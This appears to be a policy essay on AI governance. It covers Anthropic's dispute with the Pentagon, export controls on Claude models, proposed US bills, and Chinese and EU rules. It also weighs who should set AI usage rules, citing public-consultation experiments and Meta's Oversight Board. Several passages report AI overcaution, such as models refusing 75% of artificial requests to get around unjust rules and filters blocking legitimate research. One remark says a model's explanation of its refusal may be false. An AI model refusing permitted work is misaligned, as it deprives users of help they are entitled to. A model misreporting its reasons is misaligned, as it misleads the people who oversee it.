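Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, submitted a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Henderson warned that any developer that replaces Anthropic will also have to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and risking a designation. A developer that has watched Anthropic's year in court may accept the clause without asking for limits.

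Anthropic's refusal probably prevented little surveillance or autonomous warfare by itself, because the Pentagon could buy similar models elsewhere, but it forced the government to defend the clause in public.

### The order of June 12

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. The order was an export control, a type of rule normally used to keep weapons and sensitive technology out of foreign hands for national security. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so such an order can affect a French engineer in Seattle as well as a customer in Paris.

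Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. A company that sells through ordinary accounts knows how its customers pay and roughly where they are, but it rarely knows their nationality. Business customers would also have had to check the nationality of every employee who used Claude. A complete shutdown was probably the only quick way to be sure of complying.

An order aimed at foreigners also took Mythos 5 from the American cyberdefenders for whom Anthropic had reserved it. Security expert Katie Moussouris objected to the controls because defenders need such models to repair software. Excluding foreigners can also make Americans less safe, because programmers all over the world maintain the open-source software that American companies use. The government had some reason for concern, since a foreign intelligence service could use the same abilities to attack. But a rule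 based on nationality blocks foreigners who repair software, such as a Canadian working on a web browser, without stopping American criminals.

Anthropic had restored Fable 5 by early August, when it introduced a less restrictive biology filter for the model. Since October, Anthropic and the government have jointly reviewed applications for Specialized Access, the company's program for authorized attacks on critical systems. This control is much narrower than the June order, because it depends on who an applicant is and what they intend to do, and doesn't affect other customers.

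The government's view of Anthropic had meanwhile become hard to follow. In March, the Pentagon called the company a threat. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with it on its new Mythos model, which the NSA and NASA had reportedly begun to deploy. Lin thought this collaboration was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. In June, the government treated Anthropic's models as too valuable or dangerous for foreigners. Different agencies may have wanted different things, but a developer can't plan when the government's demands change every few weeks.

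### The proposals before Congress

In both disputes, officials used procurement and export laws that Congress had not written with AI usage policies in mind. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating the most advanced models, but none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. States could keep their own stronger laws.

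| Proposal | Status or sponsor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill by Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill by Senator Adam Schiff | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for a model's unintended acts against others, and possible limits on how fast abilities grow |

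Under the MONITOR Act, the government would have decided about Fable 5 before its launch rather than three days after it. Customers would have avoided a sudden shutdown, but they might have waited much longer for the model. The SAFE AI Act would regulate more of a developer's work than the other proposals, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. By then, developers will probably have replaced today's models several times.

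These proposals mainly concern models the government considers too dangerous. They would do little to settle a dispute like the one with the Pentagon, in which the developer wanted stricter limits than the government did. They could even give officials more leverage, because a regulator with the power to block a developer's next model could threaten to do so. Courts forbid officials to use such threats to suppress speech, but Anthropic's case shows that a company may wait a long time for protection and that judges can disagree widely about it. A licensing law would be safer if it required the regulator to publish its evidence and let developers challenge its decisions quickly.

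### Microsoft's call for legal limits

On December 8, the day Anthropic banned codebreaking with Claude, Microsoft asked Congress for a law against releasing AI capabilities that endanger society. One of the company's examples is AI that could break encryption, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Microsoft calls for legal limits on the most dangerous AI capabilities* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. In *Microsoft calls for urgent action to legally restrict AI before a 'crisis'*, Goldman (2026) called the request the most urgent plea yet from a large technology company. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also wants broader safeguards against misuse, according to the Associated Press's *Microsoft President Joins Industry Calls for AI Safety Guardrails* (2026).

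Limiting what a model can do is different from limiting how customers use it. Anthropic has models that can find new attacks on encryption, and tries to stop customers from using them that way. A law against releasing models with that capability would have to define when a model has it, which is difficult because codebreaking uses the same mathematics as harmless research. If developers could comply by adding a strong filter, the law would mainly require every American developer to adopt rules like Anthropic's. If a filter weren't enough, developers might have to hold back models just because they are very good at mathematics.

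If the law required all American developers to refuse the same work, attackers would have fewer alternatives to Claude. The law could also cover American open-weight models, but it would have much less effect on models that Chinese developers release for anyone to download.

Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, accused Microsoft of double standards and suspected it of trying to hold back smaller rivals. Large companies can afford lawyers and evaluations that a startup can't. But a rule isn't bad just because Microsoft doesn't follow it voluntarily, and a law would bind Microsoft too. Congress could reduce large companies' advantage by applying the limits only to models with specified dangerous abilities, regardless of the developer's size.

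### What China and the European Union require

China regulates what models say in much more detail than the United States does. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require adherence to "Core Socialist Values" and ban violent, obscene and discriminatory content, as well as content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or promotes separatism. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

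The measures also require companies to enforce these rules. A company that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem (for example, by retraining the model) and report it to the authorities. It must also warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law with its service, and report them. DeepSeek's promise to report suspected illegal activity is therefore partly a legal duty, whereas Anthropic chose most of its rules itself.

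A Chinese technical standard from 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets target rates for refusals. A company must keep at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. The company must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and culture, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. The 5% limit may help explain why DeepSeek's R1 so often gave an official answer about sensitive political subjects instead of openly refusing. A similar limit would be a useful check on overcautious filters in biology.

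The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has few rules about what a model may say. Its outright bans mostly cover actions, such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, scoring citizens' social behavior in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases. Police may use real-time facial recognition in public only in narrow circumstances. The Act puts into law some limits on surveillance that Anthropic tried to secure by contract.

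The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks to society, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 names four risks to examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The developer chooses its own safeguards, but the European Commission can ask for information, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. European officials can therefore demand that a company improve a weak filter without listing the questions it must block.

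Neither the EU's rules nor China's would have settled the Pentagon's demand. The AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so a European defense ministry could ask for the same clause, and a developer would have to rely on its freedom to decline the contract. China's measures for public services don't cover the military either, but its 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organizations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. A Chinese developer that objected to surveillance would have much less freedom than Anthropic to refuse, and a court would be unlikely to take its side.

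## Who should decide how AI may be used?

The Pentagon argued that elected officials should decide how the military uses Claude, while Anthropic wanted a say because it makes the model. Other people also have a claim to be heard, because users know what they are trying to do, the public lives with the consequences, and independent experts often understand a danger better than officials do. Scholars were studying this question years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, because social networks were already setting rules for what billions of people could post.

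### Companies that govern speech

Klonick (2018) argued in *The New Governors* that large social networks govern their users' speech. They write rules, train people to apply them and penalize users who break them, much as a state does. American law left them free to do this, because it largely protects websites from lawsuits over what users post and what the sites remove. The companies also had good reason to set rules, since many people leave a site full of abuse. But users had little direct control over the people who wrote the rules.

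In *Digital constitutionalism*, Suzor (2016) asked what limits such companies should accept. He compared the terms of service of 15 large social networks with the rule of law, the principle that people in power must follow clear rules. All 15 gave the company broad discretion and let it change the terms on its own. Most let the company close an account at any time, for any reason or none, and only about half promised to tell users about changes to the terms. A user who objected could do little except leave. In a later book, *Lawless*, Suzor bases the right to govern on the consent of the governed.

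Facebook once tried to get that consent. In 2009, it promised to obey a user vote on changes to its terms if more than 30% of active users took part. In 2012, 88% of 668,872 voters opposed a set of changes that included ending binding votes. The result would have been binding only if about 300 million people had voted, a turnout such a vote can hardly ever reach. Less than 1% of Facebook's billion users had voted, so the company went ahead with the changes.

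The philosopher Seth Lazar asks when anyone may hold this kind of power. In his view, people who hold power over others must use it for good ends, follow fair procedures and have a right to hold it. A kind dictator might pursue good ends and hold fair trials but still have no right to rule. Lazar thinks that right has to come from the people subject to the power, through democratic procedures.

Lazar also distinguishes forbidding an act from making it impossible. Citizens who think a law is unjust can break it in public and accept the penalty, and such protests have helped change bad laws. Users cannot disobey a working filter in this way, because the model never writes the answer.

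*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) separates whether a model behaves well from whether people accept its developer's right to set the rules. Social networks gave people new ways to speak and organize, but many still resented that a few companies controlled what they saw. Even a perfectly safe model could cause the same resentment. Acceptance doesn't make a rule right, since a popular ban can be unfair. But a rule that people reject is hard to maintain, because they look for ways around it or ask politicians to overturn it.

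### A tool instead of a place to publish

These arguments fit AI developers only partly. A social network decides whether other people can see something a user has already written, while an AI developer can affect whether the user writes it at all. If Facebook removes a campaigner's leaflet, the campaigner can still print it and show people what was removed, but if Claude refuses to write the leaflet, it may never exist, and nobody else learns about the refusal. The public is therefore less likely to notice unfair patterns of refusal unless researchers test for them.

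But an AI developer also has a stronger case for refusing than a social network does. The network passes on other people's words, whereas a model writes its own, so the model's developer shares more of the responsibility for them.

Leaving a chatbot is usually easier than leaving a social network. Someone who leaves Facebook loses contact with the friends who stay, but anyone can paste a question into another chatbot. AI developers therefore have a better justification than social networks for setting their own rules on ordinary tasks, though it is weaker for research that only a few models can do.

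People also use chatbots privately, such as to draft a letter to a doctor or try out an idea they would never publish, so checking every request for misuse intrudes on them more than checking public posts does. The model itself also applies many of the rules. A human moderator can explain a decision and be fired for a bad one, but a model's explanation of its refusal may be false.

### Five answers

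Whoever decides should understand the model and the subject, act before harm spreads, answer to the people affected, treat all companies alike, and have little chance to abuse that power. None of the five candidates does well on all these criteria.

**The developer.** Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, defends a company's right to decide what it sells. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduced in Society Speaks' *What should the rules for using AI look like* (2026), goes further: "I trust private companies with strong AI more than I trust the government." The developer knows most about what its model can do, including dangers it hasn't made public, and it can change a filter within days. Its main weakness is that its users can't vote it out. It may also have a commercial interest in the rules it writes. The post's author still wants officials to have some lasting influence,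 expecting that a government with no control at all would eventually "lunge and take over the whole thing".

**The user.** OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for leaving most decisions to users. If OpenAI trained its models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". So when a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one without asking for an ethical justification. Adults are responsible for what they do, and they know their purposes better than a filter can infer them.

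Models often fall short of this ideal. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested models from seven families on invented requests for help in getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models declined 75% of the time, even when they discussed what was wrong with the rule. Because the cases are artificial, the figure doesn't measure how often models refuse such requests from real users.

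Leaving decisions to users is risky because their choices may harm other people. Someone who releases a virus can't make up for it, and the police may never find them. OpenAI therefore lets users change defaults, such as the model's tone, but not a smaller set of hard rules, such as those against helping to cause a catastrophe.

**Elected government.** Lazar's argument about democratic authority supports this answer, and Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, relied on a similar idea when he defended the Pentagon against Anthropic. A law can bind every developer in a country, so an attacker can't avoid it by switching from Claude to ChatGPT, and voters can remove the people who passed it. But *Public Values in AI Governance* (2026) points out that most technical expertise is in private companies. Officials who depend on those companies for advice may end up letting them set policy. Officials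 can also use their power to punish critics, as a judge found they had done to Anthropic. American laws can also affect ChatGPT users in countries such as Kenya, who have no vote in American elections.

**The public could decide through structured consultation.** In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) want developers to ask a representative group of people how models should behave. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* adds that most people want action on AI but disagree about priorities, and that a representative public could help politicians break this deadlock. Ordinary participants aren't running for office and usually have no stake in the company. But whoever organizes the consultation chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. An hour-long online consultation also won't prepare most people to judge technical matters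 such as an attack on lattice cryptography.

**Independent or professional bodies** could decide. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser wants researchers to handle dangerous discoveries through responsible disclosure and independent review. Specialists can judge details that voters and most officials can't, and one body can advise several companies. The BioTIER test, developed by biologists, shows that a profession can set quite detailed limits. But nobody elected these experts, and researchers have an interest in keeping research unrestricted. Experts also disagree with each other, as members of the US biosecurity board did over one of the bird flu papers.

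| Who decides | Knowledge | Speed | Accountability | Consistency between companies | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Strong on the model, weaker on users' fields | Days | Weak | Weak | Rules that protect its business |
| User | Strong on the purpose | Immediate | Good only if others can identify the user | Good if all companies leave the choice to users | High for dangerous tasks |
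| Elected government | Strong on threats, weaker on models | Often years for a law, days for an order | Strong toward its own voters | Strong within one country | Censorship and retaliation |
| Public consultation | Strong on values, weak on technical detail | Months | Weak unless the result binds someone | Good if companies share the process | Slanted questions |
| Professional body | Strong in its own field | Weeks to months | Moderate if it publishes its reasons | Good if several companies accept it | Favoring its own members |

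### A weapon recipe, a political opinion and a proof

Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't explain how to make a pandemic virus. The hard questions are technical, such as which details would help an attacker and which a vaccine researcher needs. One careless company could also undo the precautions of all the others. A legislature should therefore set the aim for every company, and biologists from outside the companies should decide which details to restrict. Developers should run the filters, because only they can block a request within seconds. This arrangement would do little about open-weight models, which run outside their developers' control.

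Political opinions are different because other people can answer them. Governments have a motive to suppress criticism, and companies that depend on government contracts have a motive to help them. Users should decide what to argue, within ordinary laws against fraud and threats. A public consultation could help set defaults, such as whether a model's answers include opinions the user didn't ask for, as long as users can change them. Consistency between companies is a disadvantage here because any bias in a shared rule would affect every model. If each company makes its own choices, readers can compare several models.

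Few people can judge how dangerous a mathematical proof would be to encryption, and many of them work for AI companies or intelligence agencies. The NSA might want to keep a weakness secret so it can exploit it, while a developer that fears blame might block harmless work in number theory. A panel of independent cryptographers could better judge what researchers should delay, whom they should warn and when they can publish. The panel should also set an end date for any delay, because secrecy protects fewer people as systems move to new encryption.

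A panel of this kind would need more power than the committee that reviewed disputes over cryptography papers in the 1980s, which could only advise. If Anthropic could ignore the panel, Claude could keep refusing a cryptographer even after the panel had sided with them.

### Experiments in asking the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, have let members of the public write a chatbot's constitution, which is a list of principles that developers use in training. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and location. They left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used a website to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

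After removing duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, the researchers had 275 statements. They wanted those that people with different views supported, so they used software to sort the participants into two groups by how they had voted. They then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated chance that a member of each group would agree with it:

score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

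A statement with 95% support in one group and 40% in the other would score only 0.38, even if most participants liked it. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The resulting cutoff was a score of about 0.72.

They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well in general knowledge and math. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful but rated Anthropic's slightly better on harmlessness, a difference that was barely significant.

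The models also differed in what they refused, and neither was consistently more cautious. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with Anthropic's constitution declined to answer, while the other explained the evidence that the landing was real. But the model with the public's constitution seemed to decline survey questions about political opinions more often, probably because the participants wanted it to be unbiased.

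The experiment changed little about Claude. In 2024, Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from this research to its constitution for Claude 3. In January 2026, it published a new constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), with its own staff as lead authors. The document also credits several Claude models as authors and acknowledges feedback from outside reviewers, but Anthropic held no public vote.

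Anthropic has since consulted scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*. A discussion about mentors gave the company the idea of a tool that reminds Claude of its ethical commitments during a task, and Claude misbehaved less in several internal tests when it had the tool. But Anthropic chose the participants and said only that the conversations "might inform" its work. It also invited outside criticism of the constitution. The Integrity Institute, an association of people who work on online safety, recommended in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* that Anthropic tie the constitution's undefined ethical terms to human rights law.

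For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of up to 20 sensitive requests. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and the participants agreed with its ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

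The 80% figure partly reflects the model that did the ranking. OpenAI acknowledges that the Model Spec leaves a lot open to interpretation, and that the model had already been trained on data about human preferences. That training could have made the model agree with the participants more than the Model Spec's text alone would justify.

OpenAI adopted some of the changes its researchers drew from the results, postponed others and rejected the rest. It was cautious partly because participants judged each answer separately, without considering what would happen if ChatGPT wrote targeted political messages on a huge scale. That is a good reason not to treat the rankings as final. But OpenAI could have asked the participants about this problem, and it didn't check its final proposals with them either.

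*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) looked at people's reasons. It published about 15,000 criteria for answers to 986 prompts, some of which participants had written themselves. For a question about universal basic income, for example, participants wanted evidence from real trials and no suggestion that poor people are lazy. In a follow-up with 982 people, individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The criteria matched the group's combined ranking on about 75% of comparisons. They therefore describe a group's preferences better than an individual's, which is a reason to let users change the defaults.

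OpenAI's employees still make the final decision. Anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group of staff from different departments approves it. A broader project may make different companies' rules more consistent. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* reports that Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab planned a forum on AI agents with six companies, including Meta and Microsoft. However, taking part doesn't oblige the companies to follow the forum's conclusions.

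### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has let an outside body overrule it, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI did in these experiments. In 2020, its Oversight Board began reviewing decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the Board through a separate trust. Users who lose an appeal within Meta can apply to the Board, which publishes its reasoning. Meta must follow a ruling on an individual post unless doing so would break the law, but only has to consider the Board's broader recommendations.

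The Board's best-known case concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook suspended indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The Board, an outside body, upheld the suspension but required Facebook to follow its own rules, which didn't include indefinite suspensions. The company then set a term of two years.

Abiri thinks such a board can improve how a company uses its power but can't explain why the company should have that power. The Board's authority comes from Meta, not from the people whose posts it judges. It can also hear few cases. By the end of 2021, users had submitted more than a million appeals, and the Board had decided about 20 cases. Meta can still make major changes without the Board, as it did in January 2025 when it announced the end of its American fact-checking program. The Board later criticized Meta for acting hastily.

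A board for AI models would have to work differently, because blocked requests often contain private information or unpublished research, and a detailed ruling on a weapons question could help attackers. But one filter makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, so a board wouldn't need to hear each complaint. It could examine a random sample of blocked biology requests, with names removed, and publish the share blocked by mistake. If several developers shared the board, it would depend less on any one company's money, and biologists would face more consistent rules.

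### What users should get, whoever decides

People who disagree about who should decide often want similar procedures. Suzor asks for clear rules and fair enforcement, Abiri for understandable reasons and an impartial second look, and Abbas and colleagues for ways to report problems and get redress. OpenAI, which wants to give users a lot of freedom, also argues for published rules because they help people tell whether a refusal is intended or a mistake. Together, these demands cover published rules, notice, reasons, appeal and outside audit.

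| Demand | Who comes closest | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | All six large developers publish rules, and OpenAI also keeps a changelog | Special terms for some governments and partners; vague clauses at xAI and DeepSeek |
| Notice | Anthropic labels answers from a fallback model; Google notifies users of violations | DeepSeek's R1 often replaced a censored answer with a stock one without telling the user |
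| Reasons | Anthropic tells API customers which category of rule stopped a request | A model's own explanation may be wrong |
| Appeal | OpenAI and Google let users contest decisions; Anthropic hears appeals against bans | The company judges its own decision, and a single refusal rarely gets a review |
| Outside audit | Anthropic gives some outside evaluators access | Independent figures on how often filters block legitimate work |

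Publishing rules is the easiest demand to meet, and a company can do it without giving users much else. Meta publishes acceptable use rules for its Llama models, but its Oversight Board reviews posts on social networks, not a chatbot's refusals. Wan and colleagues' transparency index also covers more than the rules, including whether a developer has an internal or external body that reviews core issues about its model.

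Telling users that a request was blocked, and why, can weaken safety because an attacker can use that information to learn what a filter catches. A developer can reduce this problem by naming the category, such as virology, without revealing which words triggered the block. A biologist who knows the category can still apply for verified access or report a mistake. Users can't do either when a restriction is hidden, as Anthropic's original limit on AI research was.

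Appeals correct mistakes. They led Anthropic to overturn thousands of account bans in 2026, although the company was reviewing its own decisions. DeepSeek gives users only a narrow chance to object. A biologist whose request Claude refuses can report the block but has no right to a decision within a set time. Companies could hardly review every refusal, but they could promise a review to verified professionals, who have already shown who they are and what they work on.

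Developers are furthest from meeting the demand for outside audits. Anthropic gives a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. OpenAI has published tests that measure how well its models follow the Model Spec, so outsiders can check some of its claims about their behavior. Both measures help people judge the models, but an auditor would also need to see which requests filters blocked and which accounts companies closed to judge the restrictions. None of the six developers appears to have published an independent audit of these blocked requests and closed accounts.
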